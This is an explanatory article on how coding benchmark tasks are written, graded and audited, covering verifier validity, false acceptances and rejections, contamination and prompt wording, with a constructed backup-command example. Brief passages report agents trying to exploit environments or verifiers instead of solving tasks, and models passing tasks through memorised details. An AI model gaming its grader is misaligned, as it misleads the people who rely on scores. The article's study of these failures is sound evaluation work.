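# How Coding Benchmark Tasks Are Written, Verified and Checked for Validity

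## What a coding benchmark task contains and what makes it valid

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI models write software. In the kind that has dominated since 2023, each task is to change an existing program, for example by fixing a bug or adding a feature. Another program then runs tests on the result and marks it as a pass or a fail. The model's score is the share of tasks it passes. Usually nobody reads the code, so the score is informative only to the extent that the tests pass correct code and fail incorrect code.

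### The parts of a task and how grading works

A task has four parts. The *prompt* contains the instructions for the model. The *starting environment* contains a code repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project) and the language version and libraries needed to run it. The repository is fixed at one commit, a saved state with its own identifier, so that every model starts from the same files. The *verifier* is the program that grades the submission, usually a set of tests that the model cannot see. The *reference solution*, which is known to the author but not to the model, proves that the task can be solved.

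Harbor, a framework for running AI agents in isolated containers, stores each part of a task in its own file or directory. The prompt is in `instruction.md`, the environment definition in `environment/`, the verifier in `tests/` and the reference solution in `solution/`. A settings file records the commit and the resource limits. In DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark that uses this layout, the reference solution is for human reviewers and is not used in grading.

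The model normally works through a scaffold, software that lets it open files and run commands over many steps. One complete attempt, called a rollout, usually produces a patch, which lists lines to add to the repository and lines to remove.

Most of these benchmarks share a grading procedure that comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which took both its tests and its reference solutions from the history of real projects. On the code-hosting site GitHub, users report problems as issues, and contributors propose changes as pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues looked for accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. The edits to test files became the hidden tests, and the remaining edits became the reference solution, which they call the gold patch. The issue text became the prompt, and the commit that the pull request was based on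 became the starting state.

SWE-bench ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch and recorded the result of every test. A test that failed before the patch and passed after it is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the requested change was made. A test that passed both times is a regression test (SWE-bench's label is pass-to-pass), which checks that existing behavior still works. Grading ignores tests that failed both times and tests that the gold patch broke.

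To grade a submission, the SWE-bench software resets the repository to the starting commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. The submission passes only if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test passes. A test missing from the output counts as a failure, as does a patch that the software cannot apply even after automatically trying to repair its formatting. The median task has 51 regression tests and one fail-to-pass test, so typically only one test checks for the requested change.

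Tasks have kept this format since 2023, but different people now supply the parts. SWE-bench drew 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects by an almost automatic process, and the best model of the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for unclear prompts and unfair tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) still drew on project histories, but people rewrote the prompts, adding a list of requirements and, where the tests call new functions, the names those functions must have. By 2026 several benchmarks had stopped reusing old issues. The company Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE from scratch for 91 open-source projects, and each task has a hand-written verifier, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Introducing FrontierCode*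 (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by the projects' own maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each, and the grading adds a rubric for code quality to the tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but they are so long that a rollout uses an average of 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

### Who relies on the scores

Companies cite these scores when they announce new models, and practitioners use them to choose models and scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives these uses as reasons for repairing a benchmark that was already widely used. OpenAI also used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

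For that purpose, an error in either direction does harm. A model may cross a risk threshold unnoticed if its score is too low, and a company may let an agent change code it is likely to break if the score is too high. In 2024 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench systematically underestimated what models could do, because some of its tasks were hard or impossible to solve as written. In 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the screened subset, SWE-bench Verified, as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to an audit that found tests that rejected correct code, and to contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training.

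### A backup command with a new option

A constructed example makes the parts concrete. Suppose a small command-line program, `backup`, packs a source folder into an archive and stores it in a destination folder under a name that contains the date and time, such as `backup-20260314-090000.tar.gz`. Old archives pile up, and the task is to add an option that clears them away. The prompt reads:

> Add an option `--keep N` to the `backup` command. After writing the new archive, the command deletes all but the N newest archives in the destination folder. The new archive counts as one of the N. The date and time in an archive's name determine its age. Leave every other file in the folder alone. If N is not a whole number of at least 1, exit with an error and change nothing.

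The reference solution adds a few lines of Python to the program:

```python
ARCHIVE = re.compile(r"backup-\d{8}-\d{6}\.tar\.gz")

def positive_int(text):
    n = int(text)
    if n < 1:
        raise ValueError(text)
    return n

def prune(dest, keep):
    archives = sorted(p for p in dest.iterdir()
                      if ARCHIVE.fullmatch(p.name))
    for old in archives[:-keep]:
        old.unlink()

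parser.add_argument("--keep", type=positive_int)
# ... and, once the new archive is on disk:
if args.keep is not None:
    prune(args.dest, args.keep)
```

The dates in the archive names have a fixed width, so sorting the names alphabetically also sorts the archives by age. `prune` sorts the archives and deletes all but the last N.

The verifier runs the finished command the way a user would and looks at which files remain:

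```python
OLD = {"backup-20200101-120000.tar.gz",
       "backup-20200102-120000.tar.gz",
       "backup-20200103-120000.tar.gz",
       "notes.txt"}

def run_backup(tmp_path, *options):
    src, dest = tmp_path / "src", tmp_path / "dest"
    src.mkdir()
    dest.mkdir()
    for name in OLD:
        (dest / name).touch()
    result = subprocess.run(["backup", *options, src, dest])
    return result.returncode, {p.name for p in dest.iterdir()}

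def test_keep_two(tmp_path):
    code, left = run_backup(tmp_path, "--keep", "2")
    assert code == 0
    assert left & OLD == {"backup-20200103-120000.tar.gz", "notes.txt"}
    assert len(left - OLD) == 1        # the new archive

def test_without_keep(tmp_path):
    code, left = run_backup(tmp_path)
    assert code == 0 and OLD < left    # nothing deleted, one file added

def test_keep_zero(tmp_path):
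    code, left = run_backup(tmp_path, "--keep", "0")
    assert code != 0 and left == OLD   # an error, and no change
```

`test_keep_two` fails on the starting code because the program does not support the option and exits with an error. The test passes with the reference solution, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. `test_without_keep` passes on both versions, so it is a regression test.

`test_keep_zero` checks the new option, but it already passes on the starting code because a program that doesn't know `--keep` rejects every use of it, including `--keep 0`. The SWE-bench procedure would classify it as a regression test, since it sorts tests by their results in two runs, not by their purpose. A grader that ran only the fail-to-pass tests would therefore miss part of the requested feature.

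### When a task is valid

Dan and colleagues define a task as valid if every submission that satisfies the instruction passes the verifier and every other submission fails. If C is the set of submissions that satisfy the instruction and V is the set that the verifier passes, the task is valid when C = V.

C and V can differ in two ways. A *false rejection* is correct code that fails, so it is in C but not in V. A *false acceptance* is code that passes without doing what the prompt asks, so it is in V but not in C. Much of the literature uses the terms false negatives and false positives for these.

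The backup task permits a false acceptance. A submission that treats every file ending in `.tar.gz` as one of the program's own archives would pass all three tests, because the only unrelated file in the test folder is `notes.txt`. On a real disk, it would delete a user's `accounts.tar.gz`, which sorts ahead of every name that begins with `backup`. The prompt forbids this, and adding a file like `accounts.tar.gz` to the test folder would expose the error. A test can just as easily cause a false rejection. If the author had written a test that imports `prune` and calls it directly, every correct submission that gave that function a different name would fail, even though the prompt never mentions such a function.

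Validity therefore depends on whether the prompt and the verifier match, so an author can often fix an invalid task by changing either one. If the prompt asked for a function called `prune`, the test that imports it would be fair, but the prompt would then dictate part of the design.

It is hard to check whether a task meets this definition, because C and V have infinitely many members. Every SWE-bench task satisfies two minimum conditions by construction: the reference solution passes, and a no-op, a submission that changes nothing, fails. Dan and colleagues confirmed the same two conditions for all 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark. But these runs try only one member of C and one submission outside it, and the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers rejected from SWE-bench had satisfied both conditions too. It matters more whether the verifier accepts correct submissions that look unlike the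 reference and rejects wrong ones that look nearly right. OpenAI similarly describes ideal tests as ones that fully verify the function, ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts.

The definition also depends on what "satisfies" means, because a prompt may have more than one reasonable reading. If the backup prompt left out the sentence about age, some engineers would go by the date in the file's name and others by the time the file last changed, and neither group would be wrong. In one of their audits, Dan and colleagues flagged a task whenever its verifier had rejected a patch that fitted "a reasonable reading of the instruction". By that standard, C includes the solutions for every reasonable reading, so the author must either test only for what the readings have in common or write a prompt that allows only one.

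### Correct grades and the skill behind them

A task can grade every submission correctly and still be poor evidence of skill. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore distinguish outcome validity from task validity. A task has *outcome validity* when the grading result truly indicates that the agent completed the task. It has *task validity* when an agent can complete it if and only if the agent has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Dan and colleagues use "valid task" to mean a task with outcome validity.

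Zhu and colleagues illustrate a failure of task validity with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with customers, such as airline passengers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. But an agent that returns nothing also passes these tasks. It passes 38% of the airline tasks without checking any ticket rules, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. One could also call this a false acceptance, if returning nothing doesn't count as refusing the customer. Which kind of validity fails depends on how much the task requires beyond the correct end state.

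In coding benchmarks, contamination is the clearest example of a correct grade that is weak evidence of ability. If a model reproduces the gold patch word for word from memory, the verifier is right to pass it, but the model may not have been able to find the fix itself. A model that has the skill can also fail because the environment lacks a library that a sensible solution needs.

Even a set of tasks that is sound on both counts may cover a narrow part of programming. According to Epoch AI, selecting tasks that could be graded tilted SWE-bench Verified toward clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions, mostly simple bug fixes. Deng and colleagues found that 161 of its 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked whether a score of 60% means that a model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues, and had maintainers review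 296 AI-written pull requests by the standards they apply to contributions. Fixing a benchmark's verifier cannot settle that question, because it concerns how the tasks relate to work outside the benchmark.

Outcome validity and realism also conflict to some degree. A long, exact prompt makes false rejections less likely, which is why SWE-Bench Pro added its requirements. Lu and colleagues object that such prompts give models far more guidance than a human contributor gets. They made their prompts about a third as long and accepted that grading would be harder.

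### What verifier errors do to a score

The effect of false rejections and false acceptances on a benchmark score follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the true success rate, the share of a model's submissions that do what the prompt asks. Let a be the false rejection rate, the share of correct submissions that fail. Let b be the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect submissions that pass. Correct submissions then contribute p(1 − a) to the score and incorrect ones contribute (1 − p)b, so that

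observed rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b).

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a model with a true rate of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and a model with a true rate of 60% scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. Datacurve reports rates of similar size from an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers, with 8% false positives and 25% false negatives.

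In the second form of the equation, the observed rate is a straight line in p with slope 1 − a − b. The slope here is 0.7, so the observed difference between two models is 70% of the true difference. Smaller differences take more tasks to distinguish from chance. If the tasks are independent draws for each model, establishing the 14-point gap takes about 2.4 times as many tasks as the 20-point gap would with a perfect verifier.

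At these error rates, a model that gets everything wrong still scores 10%, and one that gets everything right scores 80%. The errors raise a model's score when p is below b/(a + b), which is one third here, and lower it when p is above that. As models improve, false rejections come to dominate because there are fewer incorrect submissions for the verifier to accept by mistake. This makes scores appear to plateau. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, which prompted OpenAI to ask whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures.

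Running every model several times does not help much if the false rejections come from a fixed group of tasks whose tests reject most correct solutions, because those tests will reject them again on the next run. Repetition improves only reliability, not validity, a distinction that *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from psychometrics. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if the result reflects what it was meant to measure.

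### When the errors differ between models

As long as a and b are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, scores move closer together but keep their order. Anyone who knows the two rates can recover the true values by solving the equation for p. For the 66% above, this gives (0.66 − 0.1)/0.7 = 80%.

However, there is little reason to expect the verifier's error rates to be equal across models. Suppose model A has a true success rate of 70% and model B has 65%, and the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect submissions from either. If it rejects 25% of A's correct submissions but only 10% of B's, A scores 55.5% and B scores 62%, so the better model ranks lower.

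Contamination can produce this pattern. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a task in training were more likely to pass it, because they knew details that the tests required and the prompt left out. Such a model has a lower false rejection rate than an equally able model that never saw the task. Differences in what models are good at can have the same effect without contamination. The rate a is an average over the tasks that a model solves correctly, so if the tests for new features are stricter about names than the tests for bug fixes, a model that excels at new features will have a larger share of its correct solutions rejected.

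False acceptance rates also depend on how a model behaves. In 13.8% of the rollouts on *SWE-Marathon*, agents tried to exploit the environment or the verifier instead of doing the work. If such attempts succeed, models that make them more often will have a higher b. False acceptances also affect published rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite findings that gaps in the tests had made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect.

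Mehta's measurements can be used to run the calculation on real models, if one treats the SWE-bench tests as the truth and "the model submitted a patch" as a very crude verifier. On 50 tasks with five runs each, GPT-5 submitted a patch in 100% of runs and solved the task in 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in 70% and solved the task in 50%. The crude verifier never rejects a correct patch, so a is 0 for both models. The false acceptance rate, b, is 1 for GPT-5, which submitted a patch in every failed run, and 0.4 for Gemini, which often ended a failed run without submitting one. Because of this difference, the verifier puts GPT-5 30 points ahead of Gemini, while the tests put it six points behind. Using the same a and b for every model cannot correct this error. Each model needs its own estimates, which require someone to judge a sample of that model's submissions.

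## Choosing the change that the task asks for

A task's author first chooses a change for the model to make. They can take one from a project's history, invent one, or ask a maintainer what the project has needed. This choice affects how much the task costs to produce and how closely it resembles real work. It also determines whether a solution was public before companies trained their models, which is one reason verifier error rates differ between models.

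### Three sources of changes

| Source | Example | Tasks | Repositories | Human work per task | Solution already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | Very little | Yes |
| Written from scratch | DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | A new change and a hand-written verifier | No |
| Chosen by maintainers | FrontierCode 1.0 | 150 | 36 | More than 40 hours | Often |

Making tasks from merged pull requests takes little work because the project has already supplied the change, a description and tests. These are also real changes that somebody wanted and a maintainer accepted. But contributors wrote this material to work with other people, often over long exchanges, so the description, code and tests do not always cover the same work, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed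 three problems in a single function. The SWE-bench Verified task made from it describes one of them but tests all three, so models often failed even after implementing the described fix correctly.

A mined issue can also contain its own solution. Aleithan and colleagues (2024), as cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that 33% of successful patches involved a solution already written in the issue or its comments. Screening for such faults takes much of the effort that mining saves. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates to select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about ten reviews for every task kept.

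Datacurve instead commissions changes that nobody has made. *DeepSWE*, a conference talk (Shi, 2026), describes a platform on which engineers compete to write tasks, often for projects that they maintain or contribute to heavily. A repository must have more than 500 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough sign of popularity), active contributions, a permissive license, which lets others copy and modify the code, and, in the judgment of Datacurve's experts, real users. Each task starts from a fixed commit, and the finished change is never merged into the project. The median repository supplies only one task, so familiarity with a single project does little to raise a model's score.

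Authors who know a project can judge whether its maintainers would plausibly merge an invented change, but no maintainer has actually decided whether to merge it. Shi also concedes that preferring long tasks left too few that involve debugging or refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep invented changes close to real needs. Engineers writing tasks may start from a change they once shipped or wished for, or from a long-open issue, which records a need but no solution. They may not use a bug that anyone has fixed in public. Before building anything, they submit the commit, the prompt and a grading plan for approval, so that bad ideas are rejected early. Even so, only 17 of the 39 engineers who contributed had tasks in the final set of 100.

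The maintainers who write FrontierCode's tasks draw on chains of several pull requests and on freeform requests. This lets them combine work that a project did in pieces into one coherent task, and they know which changes the project would accept. Each task takes 40 hours to write, so 150 tasks take 6,000 hours, roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

Much of this work has a public solution, although the maintainers often revise it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solution differs from the upstream pull request in 80% of its tasks, up from 60% in the original version. Audits had often found edge cases in the upstream code, and in one instance a security vulnerability. A model that reproduced the upstream code from memory might fail such a task, but the memory would still reveal which files to edit and what design to use.

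### What models remember of published fixes

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that reviewers had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the prompt does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the statement that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behavior. Django's release notes list the parameter under version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from them. A line of documentation can therefore contaminate a task even if the model has never seen the patch.

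To find out whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. It could change its strategy after each answer, and could rewrite the system prompt and the question and write the opening words of the model's reply. After every turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

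All three models reproduced a gold patch or exact details of a problem statement for at least some tasks. The published examples are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django login function after seeing a snippet of the task description. The snippet said that the function shouldn't query the database when `username` is `None`, which gives away half of the fix. The model also supplied the other half, a check on `password`.
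- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment there word for word. The fix deletes that comment, so the text was in Astropy's public code beforehand. Quoting it is better evidence that the model remembered the repository than that it remembered the fix.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID and returned details of the description, the new pattern for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change. It could hardly have guessed these.

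The study shows contamination across companies, but OpenAI did not publish the number of affected tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for a different set of models. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, from general to specific, and compared the model's answers with the hidden material. For every model, more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks elicited task-specific information that the prompt had not yet given. More than 18% elicited parts of the patch or the tests.

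A model may remember a task without needing the memory to solve it, so Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories by paraphrasing the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the fault, without changing what the programs do. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them most. The same changes did not lower pass rates on tasks newer than the models, so they do not seem to make the work itself much harder. However, they remove a model's familiarity with a well-known project as well as any memory of the fix, whereas writing a new task for a popular repository removes only the memory of the fix.

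An easier check is to compare submissions with the reference solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, measures the share of 12-token sequences in the generated code that also occur in the original. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports too little similarity between passing patches and gold patches to suggest copying. But this check would miss a case like `edit_only`, in which the model needed to have memorized only one name.

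### Why memory matters most when the prompt is vague

Suppose a real project added a `--keep` option to its `backup` command, and the hidden tests import `prune`, a name missing from the prompt. A model that writes correct code 80% of the time and has a 10% chance of choosing that name passes 8% of the time. An equally skilled model that remembers the name from the project's documentation passes 80% of the time. If the tests only ran the command, as a user would, knowing the name would not help, and remembering the entire fix could raise the pass rate by at most 20 points, from 80% to 100%.

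Remembering a task's solution helps a model more when the prompt and repository leave out something the tests require, because the model can't work out the missing decision through skill alone. If nothing is missing, a capable model can work out a solution, and memory mostly saves it effort. Memory should also help more on difficult tasks, where a model without it is more likely to fail. This fits the results in *BenchChecker* (2026), which recalculates the scores of the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified without contaminated tasks. Each submission lost more than 20% of its original score on tasks rated at one to four hours of work, and less than 10% on shorter tasks.

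Tasks with missing requirements especially distort comparisons between the best models, because once those models solve nearly all the fair tasks, most of the points they can still gain come from the flawed ones.

### Public and private tasks

Repairing a mined benchmark doesn't remove its solutions from training data. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that although SWE-Bench Pro V2's rules stop agents from looking up a fix during a run, the public fixes are older than the models.

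Vrdoljak and colleagues group the defenses against contamination into continuous collection, original authorship and access control. Continuous collection uses only tasks that are newer than a model's training data. It works with mined changes, but tasks stop qualifying as models with newer training data appear. Original authorship protects a task until its solution becomes public. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* release includes the prompts, tests and reference solutions, all of which could end up in the training data of later models. Epoch AI accordingly says only that writing the tasks from scratch "limits" contamination. For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers in benchmark files that work only if developers filter their training data for them.

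Access control (keeping tasks private) protects tasks for longer but prevents outsiders from checking them. Within a week of DeepSWE's release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran all 113 reference solutions through the tasks' verifiers for less than a dollar. Four failed, and failed again when Kim ran them separately. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were wrong, the tests were flaky or the environments had changed, but had identified four tasks that needed attention. An outside audit can also be wrong. In Kim's first run, all 113 solutions failed because Kim's machine lacked a software plugin.

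Nobody outside Cognition can run such a check on FrontierCode without the company's help, because Lu and colleagues do not plan to release the tasks. Readers have to trust the error rates the company reports. ExpertCrowd-SWE has 24 public tasks and 76 private ones. Outsiders can check the public tasks for faults, but they can infer little about the other 76 unless both groups were made and selected in the same way. A much higher score on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty would also be suspect, but with only 24 public tasks, the gap would have to be large to be distinguished from chance.

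### Conceptual and clerical difficulty

A new and realistic change can still make a poor task if it is too easy or is hard for an uninteresting reason. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) distinguishes conceptual from clerical difficulty, based on Bercovich's experience as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A conceptually difficult task requires the agent to find an approach, reason about the problem and debug what goes wrong. Clerical difficulty comes from details such as a complicated output format. An agent might fail, for example, because it put a dollar sign in a field where the tests require a plain number. Bercovich agrees that models should get formats right, but considers this a different skill from the one Terminal-Bench is meant to measure.

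An author could make the backup task harder in either way. The author could require a JSON report of the deleted files, with nine fields in a set order. More models would fail, mostly through slips. Or the author could add one sentence: "An archive left incomplete by a crash must not count as one of the N." If the program writes each archive directly under its final name, a crash leaves a broken file that looks like a good one, and the next run may delete a usable backup to make room for it. The model has to notice this problem, but can then fix it in a few lines by writing the archive under a temporary name and renaming it when it is complete.

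Making a task larger can lower scores without making the task more demanding. If a task has 30 small, independent requirements and a model meets each of them 98% of the time, it meets all 30 only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), even though no single requirement is difficult. Keeping track of many requirements is arguably a useful skill that models lack. Shi reports that Claude models dropped part of a multi-part request in about two thirds of the rollouts his team examined. A benchmark may reasonably measure this skill, but a low score is then weak evidence of whether the model can solve a hard problem.

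Larger changes do not reliably separate strong models either. DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines, about five times as many as SWE-Bench Pro's. Yet Vrdoljak and colleagues report that by late 2026, models from four companies were within 0.9 points of one another at the top of its leaderboard. The same four models are more than 30 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where the median solution changes 471 lines. The two benchmarks differ in more than size, since Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks for difficulty and give partial credit. Long tasks also cost more to run. Bercovich wrote a task to install Windows XP in an emulator, with short instructions and a tricky solution, but it was left out of Terminal-Bench because it took too long.

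ExpertCrowd-SWE required a task's difficulty to come "from reasoning, never from withheld information". Task authors could use trade-offs, such as making a program faster without giving up a stated property. They could also use a project's unwritten conventions if the model could discover them in the code. They could not rely on facts that appear nowhere in the repository, or accept only one implementation without signaling this in the prompt.

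A low pass rate does not show which kind of difficulty a task has, or even that the task is solvable as written. When Claude Opus 5 failed a new task in all five trial runs, the task's author had to investigate, because a broken grader produces the same result. An author who keeps the tasks that models fail will also collect broken ones. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 often-failed tasks it audited in SWE-bench Verified. Bercovich advises reading the failed runs. In one case, GPT-5 got stuck after opening a file in nano, an interactive text editor that it could not operate.

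## Writing the prompt

Dan and colleagues gave the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro one rule for writing prompts. If the reference solution adds a behavior that a hidden test checks, the prompt must state that behavior, but not how the reference solution implements it. Leaving out a tested behavior causes false rejections, because a model can't see the tests and may reasonably build something else. The rule excludes implementation details because they give away part of the work that the task is meant to measure.

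### Matching the prompt and the tests

This rule prevents tests from checking more than the prompt asks for, but a verifier that checks almost nothing would also satisfy it. DeepSWE aims to test everything the prompt requires and nothing else. As Shi describes it, the verifier exercises the behavior in the prompt and accepts any solution whose observable behavior is correct, whatever its internal names or structure.

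Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, express the relationship with sets. Let T be the behaviors that the tests check, P the behaviors that the prompt requires and G the behaviors of the reference solution. In a well-formed task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G.

The reference solution does everything the prompt requires, but its author also had to settle details that the prompt leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. A test for one of those details will reject correct code that handles the detail differently. Tests can also miss behavior that the prompt requires. DeepSWE's two-way match means that the tests check everything the prompt requires and nothing else.

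No author can test every possible input, and a prompt that listed every test would be very long. The median DeepSWE prompt has 273 words and the median task has 38 hidden tests, according to *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an outside survey of the benchmark. A prompt of that length has to state general rules that each cover many tests. *Relic* (2026) says a benchmark may fairly hide test instances but not requirements. If the prompt asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, a hidden test may use a JSON file the model has not seen. If the prompt asks for JSON and CSV but the tests also try YAML, they add a requirement that the prompt didn't state. A request to log an error also does not justify a test that accepts only one exact message.

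Yao and colleagues have a language model break each prompt into small, testable clauses and record whether the tests cover each one. An author can do the same by hand to find requirements that no test covers, and can also go through the tests to find checks that no clause in the prompt justifies.

### How the match fails

The prompt for one SymPy task in SWE-bench Verified describes only one of the three problems the task tests. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The prompt describes how the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. A few lines of code can fix this bug. But the original pull request also made the function work when p is not prime, which nothing in the prompt would lead a model to do. Supporting such values of p generally means factoring p, solving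 the problem for each factor and combining the answers.

OpenAI first called this kind of fault a "wide" test and renamed the category "underspecified prompts" in its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Both names make sense, since the author could fix the fault by either adding the other two problems to the prompt or removing their tests.

Omitting a single detail can be just as damaging. One SWE-Bench Pro task asks the model to make the security scanner vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test includes an application in a folder called `Sample.app` whose display name cannot be read, and expects the scanner to report `Sample`. The reference solution removes the `.app` ending, but the prompt didn't mention this and told models to preserve names exactly as returned, trimming only whitespace. Some models reported `Sample.app`, others reported the error text that had appeared in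 place of the name, and none passed. Dan and colleagues' repaired prompt tells the model to use the folder's name "with its .app extension removed" and to leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems they ran with the repaired prompt solved the task.

Sometimes the prompt and the tests contradict each other. In a task from the repository webclients, the prompt declares that a function takes an `Element`, but the hidden test passes it a `Document`. A `Document` represents a whole web page, and an `Element` represents one part of it, such as a paragraph. A solution that uses only features common to both will pass, but one that calls `getAttribute`, which only an `Element` has, will fail because it relied on the prompt. Dan and colleagues discarded this task. Their engineers corrected prompts that were wrong, but did not rewrite a prompt to match a wrong test or edit a test to match a prompt.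 That policy keeps a published benchmark's tests fixed, but an author who finds the same contradiction before release can correct the test.

A prompt that matches the tests can still give away the solution. The prompt for a task from the encrypted email program Tutanota included an instruction to update the try-catch block (code that intercepts errors) around `aes256Decrypt` in `decrypt`, which identified both the place to edit and the technique to use. The repaired prompt describes only the required result. When the cryptography library raises a `CryptoError`, it must surface as the application's own `CryptoError`, which the credential-handling code converts to `KeyPermanentlyInvalidatedError`. The model now has to find where the error gets lost. Pass rates do not expose this fault, because a task that gives away its solution looks the same as an easy one.

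*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) has a four-level scale for how much of the reference solution a piece of text discloses. Applied to the backup task, it looks like this:

| Level | What the text discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, interface | What something is called and how to invoke it | "Add an option `--keep N` to the `backup` command." |
| 1, contract | Observable behavior | "Delete all but the N newest archives." |
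| 2, mechanism | The algorithm or the helper functions | "Sort the archive names and delete all but the last N." |
| 3, transcription | The code itself, in words | "Loop over `archives[:-keep]` and call `unlink` on each item." |

A prompt that follows Dan and colleagues' rule stays at levels 0 and 1. The original Tutanota prompt was at level 2. The boundary is not always obvious. When the engineers reviewed the faults that the audits had flagged, they rejected solution leakage more often than any other fault.

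For some tasks, no wording of the prompt can satisfy the rule. If a test checks how the reference solution happens to be written, leaving that detail out of the prompt makes the test unfair, and stating it gives the solution away. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. Someone writing a new task would have to rewrite the test instead.

### When to specify a name

A name belongs in the prompt if a test uses it and a competent engineer could not work it out from the repository. In a task from the Python code checker pylint, the prompt asks for diagrams that show type hints, which are notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a new function called `get_annotation`, which the prompt doesn't mention. OpenAI notes that a correct solution does not need a function with that name, but any solution without one fails as soon as the tests load.

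*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which features evolve over several stages, describes a feature's behavior in one document and its interface in another. The second document, the interface contract, lists the names, signatures (each function's name, inputs and output), constants and error messages needed to use the feature. A language model drafts both documents from the patch and the hidden tests, and people check that the contract and the tests agree. Keeping the contract separate makes this check easier, because each name the tests call should appear either in the contract or in the existing code.

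Even benchmarks with short prompts give a function's signature when it is part of the request. One FrontierCode task asks for a function that prints all of a program's warnings, and the prompt gives its signature, `auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream &`, and the file where it belongs. The rest of the project will call this function, so its name matters to the maintainers as well as for the tests.

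The prompt's author can leave out details that the repository makes clear. *FeatureBench* (2026) tells its reviewers to approve a task only if a competent engineer could implement the feature from the prompt and the remaining code, without outside documentation. OpenAI similarly treats an omission as a fault only if the missing requirement is "not reasonably inferable". Its auditing agents had access to each task's repository because nearby code and conventions often clarify a prompt that looks ambiguous on its own.

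An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends. Suppose the `backup` command returns exit code 2 when any existing option is given a bad value. A test could then fairly require exit code 2 for a bad value of `--keep`, even if the prompt only asks for an error. If the command returns 1 for some options and 2 for others, the prompt has to specify which to use.

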